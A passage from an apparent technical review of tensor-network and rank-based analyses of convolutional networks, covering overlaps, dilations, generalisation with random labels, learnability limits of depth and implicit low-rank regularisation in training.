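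Levine and colleagues attribute the gain to this reuse of intermediate values. A tensor network cannot imitate the reuse directly because it cannot copy an arbitrary list. For example, the copy tensor turns the list $(1,1)$ into the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whereas a true copy would be $(1,1)\otimes(1,1)$, which has four ones. Levine and colleagues solve this by repeating the inputs. Each reused value gets its own branch of the tree, and all branches that belong to the same patch must receive the same input.

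Sharir and Shashua tested overlaps in ReLU networks with 2-by-2 max pooling on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks had five blocks and differed in window size and number of channels. To make the training set hard to memorise, they shifted and flipped the images in one experiment and altered the colours in another. They measured accuracy on these training images. With shifted images, a network with 1-by-1 windows needed more than 2,048 channels to match networks with 64 channels and windows larger than 2 by 2. A 1-by-1 network of that size has about 17 million weights, compared with about 150,000 for the 64-channel network with 3-by-3 windows. With altered colours, no 1-by-1 network they trained matched even the smallest overlapping one, which had 2-by-2 windows and 16 channels. Overlapping networks with equal numbers of weights did about equally well.

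Sharir and Shashua acknowledge that overlaps might help because they make training easier. Weight sharing is another possible explanation. As in the pooling-window experiments, a network with shared weights and no overlaps cannot detect rearrangements within a window, so however wide the network is, it cannot distinguish a vertical edge in the window from a horizontal one. Any overlap removes this limitation, which would also explain why the smallest overlap helped so much and larger ones added little.

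### Mixed dilations

In a *dilated* convolution, the filter combines positions that are some distance apart. WaveNet, a network for generating audio, uses filters of size 2 with distances 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that $L$ layers cover $2^L$ time steps. The order of the distances determines which time steps merge first, as pooling windows do in images, and each order corresponds to a different tree.

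In *Boosting Dilated Convolutional Networks with Mixed Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen, Tamari and Shashua (2017) studied two such networks that run side by side and exchange half their channels at certain layers. For example, with eight time steps, network A first merges 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, while network B first merges 1 with 3, 2 with 4, 5 with 7 and 6 with 8. After the next merge, both have the groups 1–4 and 5–8. We partition the time steps into $I=\{1,3,5,6\}$ and $J=\{2,4,7,8\}$, and give every layer $r$ channels.

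| Merging order | Rank from steps 1–4 | Rank from steps 5–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $r^2$ | $r$ | $r^3$ |
| Network B | $r$ | $r^2$ | $r^3$ |
| A for steps 1–4, B for steps 5–8 | $r^2$ | $r^2$ | $r^4$ |

The entries come from a theorem that bounds the rank using the largest blocks of $I$ and $J$ that the tree keeps whole. The rank is at most $r$ raised to the number of blocks in $I$ or in $J$, whichever is smaller. For almost all weights, it is at least $r$ raised to the number of places below the top of the tree where a block of $I$ merges directly with a block of $J$. The two bounds are equal in this example.

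Exchanging channels at the four-step groups lets the mixed network imitate the third row, at the cost of doubling the channels. More exchange points allow more combinations, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of such points. To match the third row, network A or B alone would need about $r^{4/3}$ channels. If the two networks differ in the order of $k$ layers at a time, the requirement rises to

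$$(r/2)^{\,2/(1+2^{1-k})}.$$

For $k=4$ and $r=128$, this is about 1,600 channels, which means roughly 80 times as many weights as the mixed network. The gap is almost quadratic, much smaller than the exponential gap from depth. Proving it required tighter rank bounds than the earlier work on pooling windows had provided.

The proof covers only products, but the experiment used ReLU networks with 12 layers and 32 channels per layer to classify speech sounds in TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences. Accuracy rose as more layers exchanged channels. Computation and the number of weights stayed the same, so size cannot explain the improvement, though easier training might.

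### Residual connections and normalisation

A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output. Cohen, Tamari and Shashua point out that a tree describes only networks in which each input reaches the output by a single path, and residual connections create many paths. All the results for circuits still hold if the connection skips a single 1-by-1 convolution with weight matrix $W$ and no activation, because it then only replaces $W$ with $W$ plus the identity. Real residual connections skip several overlapping convolutions with ReLUs between them, so this argument does not cover them.

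Normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a convenient range. *Batch normalisation* uses fixed averages after training, so it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. A circuit's weights and biases can absorb both constants. *Layer normalisation* divides by a quantity computed from the current image, so the score is no longer a polynomial in the weights. If that quantity is computed over many positions, it also links regions that the tree keeps separate.

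The table shows how far the rank bounds reach.

| Feature of a real network | In circuits with products | With ReLU and ordinary pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Greater depth | Proof, for almost all weights | Proof with max pooling, for some weights |
| Choice of pooling windows | Proof | Experiment; proof of one cap with average pooling |
| Choice of channel widths | Proof | Experiment |
| Overlapping windows | Proof | Experiment, on training accuracy |
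| Mixed dilations | Proof | Experiment |
| Batch normalisation, after training | Carries over by absorbing constants | Not at all |
| Layer normalisation | Not at all | Not at all |
| Residual connections | Only around one linear 1-by-1 convolution | Not at all |

Recent work has mostly left these gaps open. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) still presents the field through hierarchical decompositions for depth and graph cuts for entanglement, and Borsoi and colleagues tie the expressivity results to sum-product networks and to networks with polynomial activations. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) represents ordinary ReLU networks exactly. It writes ReLU as $(x+|x|)/2$ and turns a network of $L$ layers and constant width $p$ into a chain of $2L$ tensor layers. But each rank in this chain describes a single layer, and composing layers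 can raise the rank of the whole function. For example, $x+y$ has separation rank 2, while $\max\{0,x+y\}$ has infinite separation rank. The ranks in the chain therefore don't bound how strongly the network relates two regions of an image.

*Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states* (2025) comes closer to such a limit. It proves an upper bound on the entanglement of quantum states represented by neural networks. The number of non-linear operations limits the entanglement, largely independently of how the layers are connected. The bound can therefore cover networks that no tree describes, but it can't guide the choice of pooling windows or channel widths.

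## What an architecture's maximum rank cannot say about generalisation

The rank bounds describe which functions a network of a given size can represent. They might also help explain why trained convolutional networks do well on new images. Cohen and Shashua ask why the small fraction of functions that a deep network can compute "is so successful in practice". They answer that square pooling windows let the network represent relations between nearby pixels, which are the strongest relations in natural images, without having to be very large.

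An explanation of generalisation based on maximum rank needs two claims. The first is that a small network can represent a function that does well on new images. The second is that either the functions that fit the same training images but do badly on new ones need a larger network than the one being trained, or training avoids them for some other reason. The high ranks support only the first claim.

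### The same architecture fits true and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the correct labels, then replaced every label with a random class and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted 100% of the training labels both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. Both runs used neither weight decay nor altered copies of the images, two common remedies for overfitting.

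Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted the training set when the images themselves were random noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) kept the conclusion in a republished version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

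Both runs used the same architecture, so no property of the architecture alone can explain why one network generalised and the other did not. Zhang and colleagues use this argument against the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. It applies equally to maximum rank, which a convolutional arithmetic circuit attains for almost all weights.

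They did not test such circuits, but a simple construction shows that the argument covers them. With black-and-white pixels and the representation functions $b$ and $1-b$, one channel of a shallow circuit can return 1 for a chosen image and 0 for every other, by multiplying $b$ at that image's white pixels by $1-b$ at its black ones. With separate weights at every position, 20,000 channels can therefore fit any labelling of 20,000 different images, and a deep circuit with as many channels can compute the same function. These weights may give a low rank. But on every training image the correct class scores 1 higher than any other, so a small enough change to all the weights leaves the predictions on those images unchanged, and almost every such change brings the rank to its maximum across every partition. Any labelling, even a random one, therefore has a circuit of maximum rank that fits it.

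A defender of the rank account can reply that it compares different architectures on the same data, not different labels on the same architecture. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this reply. Without the two remedies, AlexNet (an earlier convolutional network) and a fully connected network with three hidden layers also fitted all the true training labels, but their test accuracies were 76.07% and 52.39%. The three networks have between 1.4 and 1.7 million weights each, so architecture clearly affects generalisation even when size and training fit are about equal. The experiment doesn't show whether rank contributes to this effect, because it did not measure rank and the three networks differ in many ways.

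### Sixteen functions that fit the same examples

A high maximum rank does not determine how a network labels inputs outside its training set. For example, suppose the inputs are four bits, and the training set contains the 12 inputs whose left pair $(x_1,x_2)$ differs from the right pair $(x_3,x_4)$. The other four inputs form the test set. A function that fits the training set can return 0 or 1 on each test input, so 16 functions fit. Half of them are right on any given test input, so their average test accuracy is 50%. Knowing that a circuit can represent all 16 therefore gives no reason to expect it to learn the right one.

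The next table sorts the 16 functions by their rank across the halves partition, for two different target functions.

| Target function | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$ | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

For the first target, only one of the 16 functions has rank 1, and that function is the target itself, so a circuit with one channel in its last hidden layer cannot represent the other 15. (If scores other than 0 and 1 are allowed, this circuit still has some freedom, because the scores for 1111 and 0000 only have to multiply to 1.) A circuit with four channels in each hidden layer can represent all 16. The narrow circuit has the advantage because its maximum rank is low.

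For the second target, the right function is the only one of rank 4 among the 16 that fit the training set. The narrow circuit can fit the training set by returning 0 everywhere, which is wrong on all four test inputs. The wide circuit can represent the right function, but it can also represent the other 15.

A limit on rank therefore helps if it excludes wrong functions and keeps the right one. This is consistent with the rank account, since square windows limit the rank between large separate regions, and those may be the right limits for natural images. However, networks of practical size seem to exclude very little.

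Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of randomisation. Suppose a fifth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are random, and we treat the 40,000 images with true labels as the training set and the other 10,000 as a test set. A network that fits all 50,000 labels has perfect training accuracy but gives the true class for only about 10% of the test images. The architecture can therefore represent functions that fit 40,000 correct labels and fail on new images. Ordinary training on true labels does not produce such a function, so an explanation of generalisation has to involve training and the data as well as the architecture.

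Fitting a finite set of labels does not require depth either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network. The theorems on depth concern a function's values on all possible inputs, and a training set fixes only a few of those values.

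### Equal ranks, different distances

Two networks with the same rank can relate the same regions to very different degrees, because rank counts even singular values that are close to zero. Consider again the circuit that tests 32 pairs of bits. Let each test return 1 if both bits are 1, $t$ if both are 0, and 0 if they differ. Across the interleaved partition, the rank is $2^{32}$ for every non-zero $t$. The distance $D$ from the nearest separable function is

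$$D=\sqrt{1-(1+t^2)^{-32}}\qquad(0<t\le1).$$

This value is almost exactly 1 for $t=1$, but 0.52 for $t=0.1$ and 0.06 for $t=0.01$. Changing one kind of weight takes the circuit from one extreme nearly to the other without changing its rank.

Cohen and Shashua partly answer this by showing that their deep circuit can reach a large distance $D$ as well as a high rank. They compare $D$ to mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence. Mutual information applies only to probability densities, and it measures the distance to the product of the two groups' own distributions, which need not be the closest separable function. Unlike the maximum rank, $D$ depends on a circuit's weights, so it could in principle differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

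However, a large distance does not mean that a function is good. Suppose each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs is assigned $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Across a partition into two groups of eight bits, the values form a 256-by-256 matrix. Its largest singular value is typically about 32, which accounts for about 1.6% of the sum of squares, so $D$ is about 0.99. By this measure, the random function relates the two groups about as strongly as an exact rule does, since the test of whether eight pairs of bits match has a distance of 0.998 across the interleaved partition.

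### Functions that gradient descent does not find

Even if an architecture can represent the right function, training may not find it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, study this problem with fractals. Their main theorem uses the Cantor set. Let $C_n$ be what is left of the interval from 0 to 1 after $n$ steps, each of which removes the middle third of every remaining piece. The task is to tell points in $C_n$ from points in the gaps. A ReLU network of width 10 with $2n+1$ layers can do this without error, because each block of layers folds the two copies of the pattern onto each other. A network with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows exponentially with $n$.

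The theorem concerns the gradient at the start of training, averaged over the whole data distribution. Half of the examples are points in $C_n$ and the other half are points in the gaps. Let $q$ be the share of all examples that lie in gaps removed during the first $n'$ steps, where $n'<n$. For a network with $t$ layers of width $k$, suppose that

$$n'>\frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no component of the gradient with respect to the weights exceeds $5q$. The proof assumes small weights drawn uniformly at random, biases of $1/2$, and the hinge loss $\max\{1-y\,h(x),0\}$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $h(x)$ is the score.

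In the hardest case, all the gap examples come from the last step, so $q=0$ for every $n'<n$ and the gradient is exactly zero. The gradient vanishes because the pieces left after many steps are so short that the network's slope probably does not change inside any of them. The score is then a straight line on each piece. The points of $C_n$ lie in the two outer thirds and the gap points in the middle third, so the line has the same average over both sets of points. Their contributions to the gradient cancel, and the network's error is at least $1/2$, no better than guessing.

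For a network with 101 layers of width 100 and $\delta=0.01$, 50 steps are enough for at least 99% of random starting points to have a gradient of zero, even though the network can represent the classifier exactly. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the resulting noise is very unlikely to help, because the loss is flat almost everywhere. They conjecture that gradient-based training of a deep network fails with high probability whenever the error of shallower networks on the task approaches $1/2$ exponentially fast as their depth decreases.

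The example is extreme, since the gaps removed in step 50 are about $1.4\times10^{-24}$ wide, too narrow for double-precision numbers near 1 to resolve. Their own experiments suggest a milder conclusion, that depth can help in practice, at least when the task also has coarse structure that a shallower network can capture. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor pattern with five levels and tested them on 5,000 more. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, wide five-layer networks made almost no errors, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as more of the negative examples came from the finest level. On the Sierpiński triangle, another fractal, the distribution of negative examples over the levels made no apparent difference once the network was wide enough.

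Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, prove part of the conjecture for more general targets. Let $f_1,f_2,\dots$ be functions on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions with values between $-C$ and $C$, and let the inputs be uniformly distributed. Always returning 0 gives a hinge loss of 1. Suppose that no three-layer ReLU network of width up to $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ gets the loss for $f_n$ below $1-1/\alpha(n)$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial. Then $T+1$ steps of gradient descent on a model with $p(n)$ parameters lower the loss by at most

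$$\frac{21\,L^2C^2\max\{1,\eta^2\}\sqrt{d\,p(n)}}{\alpha(n)}\,T^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ bounds how fast the model and its gradient change near the starting point. If the number of steps and the number of parameters grow only polynomially, the improvement is negligible. A deep network can represent one such target, a version of Telgarsky's sawtooth that takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, but gradient descent cannot learn it under these conditions.

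The theorem assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution instead of estimates from samples. As stated, it covers smooth activations in the trained network but not ReLU. It also keeps the input dimension fixed, while the tensor results let the number of patches grow. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent is much harder to analyse, and cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

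Their second theorem allows the input dimension to grow. It concerns *statistical query* algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data and never see individual examples. Such an algorithm can do slightly better than guessing if and only if a weighted sum of polynomially many fixed features can. Parities do not meet this condition. A parity depends on whether the number of ones among a chosen subset of the bits is odd or even, and the task is to find the subset. With 64 bits there are $2^{64}$ parities, all uncorrelated with one another. Any function with values between $-1$ and $1$ has a typical correlation of at most about $2^{-32}$ with them, so averages reveal almost nothing about which parity is the right one. (An algorithm that sees individual examples can find the subset by solving linear equations.)

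A function's separation rank does not determine how hard it is to learn. A parity is a product of one factor per bit, so its separation rank is 1 across every partition, and a shallow circuit with a single channel can compute it. The function that returns 1 if more than half of 64 bits are ones, and 0 otherwise, has rank 32 across the halves partition. Yet gradient descent learns it easily with a single layer of weights, whereas parity is much harder to learn.

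None of these theorems concerns convolutional arithmetic circuits, and in most practical tasks a simple model can at least weakly approximate the target function. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that shallower networks often do well on real data, though not as well as deeper ones. Still, the theorems suggest that the functions for which depth is most necessary may be among the hardest to learn. The exact rank cannot identify these functions, because a function that a shallow circuit approximates closely can have the same rank as one that it cannot approximate at all.

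Depth can also help without adding to the functions a network can represent. Cohen describes an analysis, done with Sanjeev Arora and Elad Hazan, of *linear networks*, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so with wide enough layers, depth does not change what the network can represent. But gradient descent on the separate matrices favours directions in which the product has already moved. In the experiment shown, a three-layer linear network reached a low training loss faster than a single layer. So when a deeper network does better, the additional functions it can represent may not be the reason.

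### What the pooling experiments measured

The experiments with blobs provide the most direct evidence for the rank account. Cohen and Shashua give the shallow circuit's training and test accuracy as one rounded figure. The table compares this figure with the results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without the two remedies for overfitting.

| Network and task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap, in points |
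|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow circuit, closedness | about 62% | about 62% | about 0 |
| Shallow circuit, symmetry | about 77% | about 77% | about 0 |
| Inception, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| AlexNet, true labels | 100% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, true labels | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Inception, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |

The shallow circuit has low test accuracy because it failed to fit its training data. The CIFAR-10 networks all fitted their training labels but differed in how well they generalised to new images.

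The other experiments also do not show that, of two networks that fit the training data equally well, the one with more suitable rank bounds does better on new data. Sharir and Shashua measured accuracy on training images when they compared overlapping windows. For the networks with mixed dilations, Cohen plots training and validation accuracy on one axis running from about 68% to 72%, so the two cannot be far apart, and both rose as the networks exchanged channels at more layers. One can still argue from rank that a network must be able to represent a good function before it can generalise well.

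### A test of generalisation

A proper test has to compare architectures that fit the training data equally well and look for a difference in test accuracy. The blob tasks would be a good starting point, because the rank account makes opposite predictions for closedness and symmetry. The circuits should have separate weights at every position, to rule out the effects of weight sharing. The experimenter would widen both the square-window and the mirror-window circuits until each fits every training image, and stop training them at the same loss. Even with 4,096 channels in every layer, the rank bounds for the two kinds of window would be far apart. If the rank account is right, square windows should still give better test accuracy on closedness, and mirror windows on symmetry.

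Shuffling pixels would allow a finer comparison. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way and found that their networks could still fit the training set. In a circuit whose patches are single pixels, this has the same effect as changing the pooling windows. One could shuffle the pixels only within 4-by-4 blocks, then within 8-by-8 blocks, and so on. The smallest shuffles leave the rank bounds between whole blocks unchanged, so they should do little harm on a task that depends on relations between distant blocks. They should reduce accuracy on closedness, which is a local property. A fully connected network would serve as a control, since pixel order makes no systematic difference to it.

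To test whether limited expressiveness explains an architecture's lower test accuracy, the experimenter could train it again on the training and test images together, all with their true labels. If it could not fit both sets, limited expressiveness might explain the result. If it could, the architecture can represent a function that classifies all of these images correctly, and the first run found a different one. The maximum rank would be the same in both runs, so the comparison would have to use the functions that training found.

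## Measuring the rank that training reaches

Many functions can fit the same training data equally well. *Implicit regularisation* is the tendency of gradient-based training to reach some of these functions rather than others. To test whether training tends towards low rank, one can give a circuit far more channels than a task needs, train it from small random weights and examine the resulting tensor.

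*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) measured the rank that training reaches in shallow circuits. If each patch takes only a few values, a function of the patches is a table of numbers, and learning the function means filling in the table from some of its entries. In one experiment, a circuit was trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a 10-by-10-by-10-by-10 table of CP rank 5. The circuit had 40,000 weights and 1,000 channels, enough to represent any table of that size. When the initial weights were small enough (a standard deviation of 0.005), only five of the channels grew far from zero, and the circuit reproduced the other 8,000 entries accurately. A table of rank 5 can be described with 200 numbers, so 2,000 entries can be enough to determine it if training keeps the rank low. With fewer training entries, the circuit reached a rank below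 5.

### Why components grow one at a time

Each channel contributes one component to the tensor, the outer product of its $N$ lists of weights. Let $\sigma$ be the component's size, which is the product of the lengths of its lists. Let the *pull* $\gamma$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if the component grew without changing direction. Razin and colleagues analyse *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They show that the squared length of every list in a component changes at the same rate, $2\gamma\sigma$. Lists that start with equal lengths therefore keep equal lengths. If $a$ is the common length, then $\sigma=a^N$ and

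$$\frac{da}{dt}=\gamma\,a^{N-1},\qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\gamma\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}.$$

For $N\ge3$, $\sigma$ is raised to a power greater than 1, so a small component barely changes while a large one grows quickly. The equation holds approximately if the lists start with slightly different lengths, as they do when the initial weights are small and random.

Take the function of three bits that returns 1 if all three are equal. Its tensor has CP rank 2, with one term for 111 and one for 000. Suppose the circuit has two components, each already pointing in the direction of one term, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors over all eight inputs. The pull on a component of size $\sigma$ is then $1-\sigma$, and

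$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=3\,\sigma^{4/3}(1-\sigma).$$

The table shows what happens when the lists of the second component start 20% shorter than those of the first.

| Initial lengths | First reaches 0.5 | First reaches 0.99 | Size of the second at that time | Second reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.08 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 0.15 | 11.6 |
| 0.01 and 0.008 | 99.1 | 100.8 | 0.00007 | 124.1 |

With the smaller start, the tensor stays very close to rank 1 for more than 20 units of time after the first component has finished growing. If training stopped during that time, the circuit would recognise 111 but not 000. With more training, the tensor reaches rank 2, because no tensor of lower rank fits the data.

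### The order in which components appear

The same equation with $N=2$ describes a matrix written as a product of two factors. Components with equal pulls then grow at the same percentage rate, so a 20% difference in initial length remains 20% until one of them nears its target. When the initial weights are very small, the pulls determine which component appears first. For $N\ge3$, the initial lengths matter too. With $N=3$, a component with pull $\gamma$ and initial length $a_0$ takes off at a time of roughly $1/(\gamma a_0)$. A component with pull 1 and initial length 0.01 therefore takes off at about 100, before one with pull 2 and initial length 0.004, which takes off at about 125.

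Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, proved a complete version of this picture for one class of targets. These targets have order 3 or more, and their terms are orthogonal to one another in every mode, as in the three-bit example. Each pairing of a circuit component with a target term has a take-off time that depends on the random initial weights. In the limit where the initial weights go to zero, training goes through the pairings in order of these times and skips any whose component or term is already matched. If the circuit has fewer components than the target has terms, the terms it learns may not be the largest, so low-rank learning does not always find the best approximation of a given rank.

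### Hierarchical tensor rank

Reordering the patches does not change CP rank, so a preference for low CP rank cannot depend on which parts of an image are close together. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) extended the analysis to deep circuits, where the pooling tree groups neighbouring patches.

The *hierarchical tensor rank* of a tensor is the list of its matrix ranks across the canonical partitions. Each canonical partition separates one patch, or one larger block that pooling merges, from all the other patches. With pooling in pairs, the test of whether $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ has rank 2 for each patch and rank 1 for each pooled pair. The test of whether $x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$ has rank 2 for each patch and rank 4 for each pooled pair. The list does not include the rank across the interleaved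 partition, so the version of the first test with 32 pairs has no entry above 2, although its CP rank is about 4.3 billion. A deep circuit biased toward low hierarchical rank can therefore still learn functions that a shallow circuit could compute only with an impractical number of channels.

Two lists may have no natural order, since one can be lower for some blocks and higher for others. Razin and colleagues prove that in some completion problems several lists are minimal, so there may be no single lowest hierarchical rank.

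The analysis follows a *local component* instead of a whole component. A local component belongs to one channel at one pooling window, and consists of the lists of weights that enter the channel, one from each position in the window, and the list of weights that leave it. If there are $L$ lists in all, the local component's size follows the earlier equation with $L$ in place of $N$. Windows of two positions give $L=3$, as in the three-bit example, and 2-by-2 windows give $L=5$ and a power of $8/5$. The rank for each block that a window merges is at most the number of local components at that window, so if few local components grow, the tensor stays close to one of low hierarchical rank.

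In a test with four modes of dimension 8, the target had rank 5 for every block. The circuit had 512 local components at each window, was trained on 2,048 of the 4,096 entries, and reconstructed the target with a relative error of 0.005. The singular values across the halves partition grew one after another, but those across the interleaved partition did not. This agrees with the theory, which predicts low rank only for blocks in the tree. However, the target came from the same tree, and a random target of this kind has rank 25 across the interleaved partition. An accurate solution had to reproduce that rank, so the test does not show what training would do if a solution with low rank across both partitions existed.

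### What the theorems leave open

The growth equations hold for any smooth loss, but only for circuits that have linear activations, product pooling and separate weights at every position, and that are trained by gradient flow from small or balanced initial weights. They describe how fast a component grows under a given pull but do not determine the pull.

For shallow circuits, Razin and colleagues prove that the tensor follows a path of rank-1 tensors for any chosen length of time if the initial weights are small enough. The required initial scale shrinks exponentially with that length of time. The theorem assumes the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and one component that starts sufficiently larger than all the others. If all the rank-1 paths lead to the same solution, training reaches that solution. The theorem does not cover the growth of the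 second or later components.

For deep circuits, there is no proof that training reaches the lowest possible rank. With $L=3$, the argument compares two local components at the same window, the first of which starts larger. If the pull on the first is always at least as strong as the pull on the second, then the second satisfies

$$\sigma_2(t)\le\Bigl(\sigma_1(t)^{-1/3}+\frac{c}{\alpha}\Bigr)^{-3},$$

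where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights and $c$ is a positive constant. However large the first component becomes, the second stays below $(\alpha/c)^3$. Nobody has proved that the pulls satisfy this condition throughout training. In the three-bit example they don't, because the pull on the first component weakens as it approaches its target, and the second component eventually grows.

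Another theorem uses the sizes of the small local components to bound how far the network's tensor is from one of low hierarchical rank, but the bound is too weak to use as a numerical test. If 64 patches are pooled in pairs and the largest weight matrix has norm 2, the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 1 only when these components add up to less than about $7\times10^{-40}$ at each window.

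Small initial weights are also impractical for shallow circuits with many inputs. With 784 pixels and lists of initial length 0.01, the growth equation gives a take-off time of about $10^{1561}/\gamma$. Deep circuits keep the lower power of $4/3$, but the pull on each local component has the weights of the other layers as a factor, and these also start small.

### Fitting digits with an imposed rank

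Razin and colleagues also tested whether functions of low CP rank can fit real images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, with 60,000 training images each, and rounded every pixel to black or white. They made ten tasks from each dataset, each to tell one class from the rest. One image in ten belongs to the class, so always answering 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.09. For every rank from 1 to 15, they looked for the function with the lowest training error.

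Functions of rank 1 already fitted both datasets well and predicted the test images well. With shuffled labels, or with noise in place of the images, the training error at rank 1 stayed close to 0.09. A rank-1 function has only 1,568 adjustable numbers here, two for each of the 784 pixels. In the paper's experiments, linear predictors also had errors not far from 0.09, even on the real data.

The experiment measures how low a rank is sufficient, not the rank that training reaches. The number of channels limited the rank, the optimiser was Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and the weights started near 1 instead of near 0 for numerical stability. The experiment also shows that a low-rank function can fit random data. With all 256 grey levels, a rank-1 function has about 200,000 parameters, and Razin and colleagues could easily fit both the real and the random data with it. Rank 1 was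 restrictive only when each pixel could take just two values.

The result also weakens one argument for high rank. Like a parity, a rank-1 function has separation rank 1 across every partition, so by this measure it models no correlation between regions. Such a function can still predict well on these tasks.

### A penalty that encourages long-range dependence

If training tends to produce low rank between distant blocks, a convolutional network may fail to learn long-range relations that it could represent. Razin and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 and ResNet34, two widely used image classifiers with residual connections. In the IsSameClass tasks, the networks had to determine whether two CIFAR-10 pictures on a black background showed the same class of object. The gap between the pictures ranged from 0 to 160 pixels. In the Pathfinder tasks, the networks had to determine whether a dashed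 curve connected two circles, and the length of the curve varied. IsSameClass had 5,000 training images and Pathfinder had 10,000. Each had 10,000 test images.

As the distances grew, test accuracy fell, in many cases to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Yet without the new penalty, the networks always fitted their training images perfectly.

The penalty follows from the definition of separation rank. If the score is a single product $g(x_I)\,g'(x_J)$, changing the pixels in $J$ only rescales its gradient with respect to the pixels in $I$ (and may reverse its sign). Let $x'$ be the image $x$ with the pixels in $J$ replaced by those of another image, and let $\nabla_I f$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels in $I$. The penalty is a constant times the average of

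$$\frac{\bigl|\langle\nabla_I f(x),\nabla_I f(x')\rangle\bigr|}{\|\nabla_I f(x)\|\,\|\nabla_I f(x')\|}.$$

This ratio is 1 for every separable function and lower when the contents of $J$ change the direction of the gradient. It is also 1 for a sum $g(x_I)+g'(x_J)$, so the penalty does not count a sum as dependence, while separation rank does.

The penalty significantly raised both networks' test accuracy on the long-range tasks without any change to their architecture. Weight decay and dropout alone did not prevent the decline, but ResNet18 with dropout and the new penalty had high accuracy at every distance. More training data raised accuracy overall but did not change the pattern.

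These results are strong evidence that limited expressiveness did not cause the failures, since the same architecture succeeded with a different training objective. The evidence that low rank caused them is weaker, because the growth equations do not cover the ReLU activations, overlapping windows and residual connections in ResNets. Razin and colleagues also did not report the networks' ranks before or after adding the penalty. In the IsSameClass tasks, $I$ and $J$ were the positions of the two pictures, so the penalty also gave the network information about which regions to compare. Pathfinder is a fairer test in this respect because $I$ and $J$ were random 2-by-2 patches.

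### Other explanations of low rank

An older account holds that training prefers weights or functions with a small norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* gives a counterexample in which low rank and small norm conflict. The task is to complete the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is unknown. With $x=0$ the two singular values are equal, and any larger $|x|$ increases their sum. Suppose that a product of two or more matrices represents the solution and that its determinant is positive at the start, which has a probability of one half for typical random weights. Under gradient flow the determinant stays positive, but every exact solution has determinant $-1$. To fit the known entries ever more closely while keeping the determinant positive, training has to make $x$ ever larger. When $x=100$, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01. The exact rank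 is still 2, but the matrix is very close to rank 1, and its norm grows without limit.

The counterexample shows that norms do not explain this kind of training in general, but they can still produce low rank in other settings. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains how weight decay, which penalises the squared weights of each factor, also penalises the product of the factors in a way that removes small singular values. The effect is stronger with more factors. Even without an explicit penalty, classifiers that keep training after fitting the data can also move towards small norms relative to their scores. Low rank in a network trained with weight decay therefore does not prove that the one-at-a-time growth caused by small initial weights took place.

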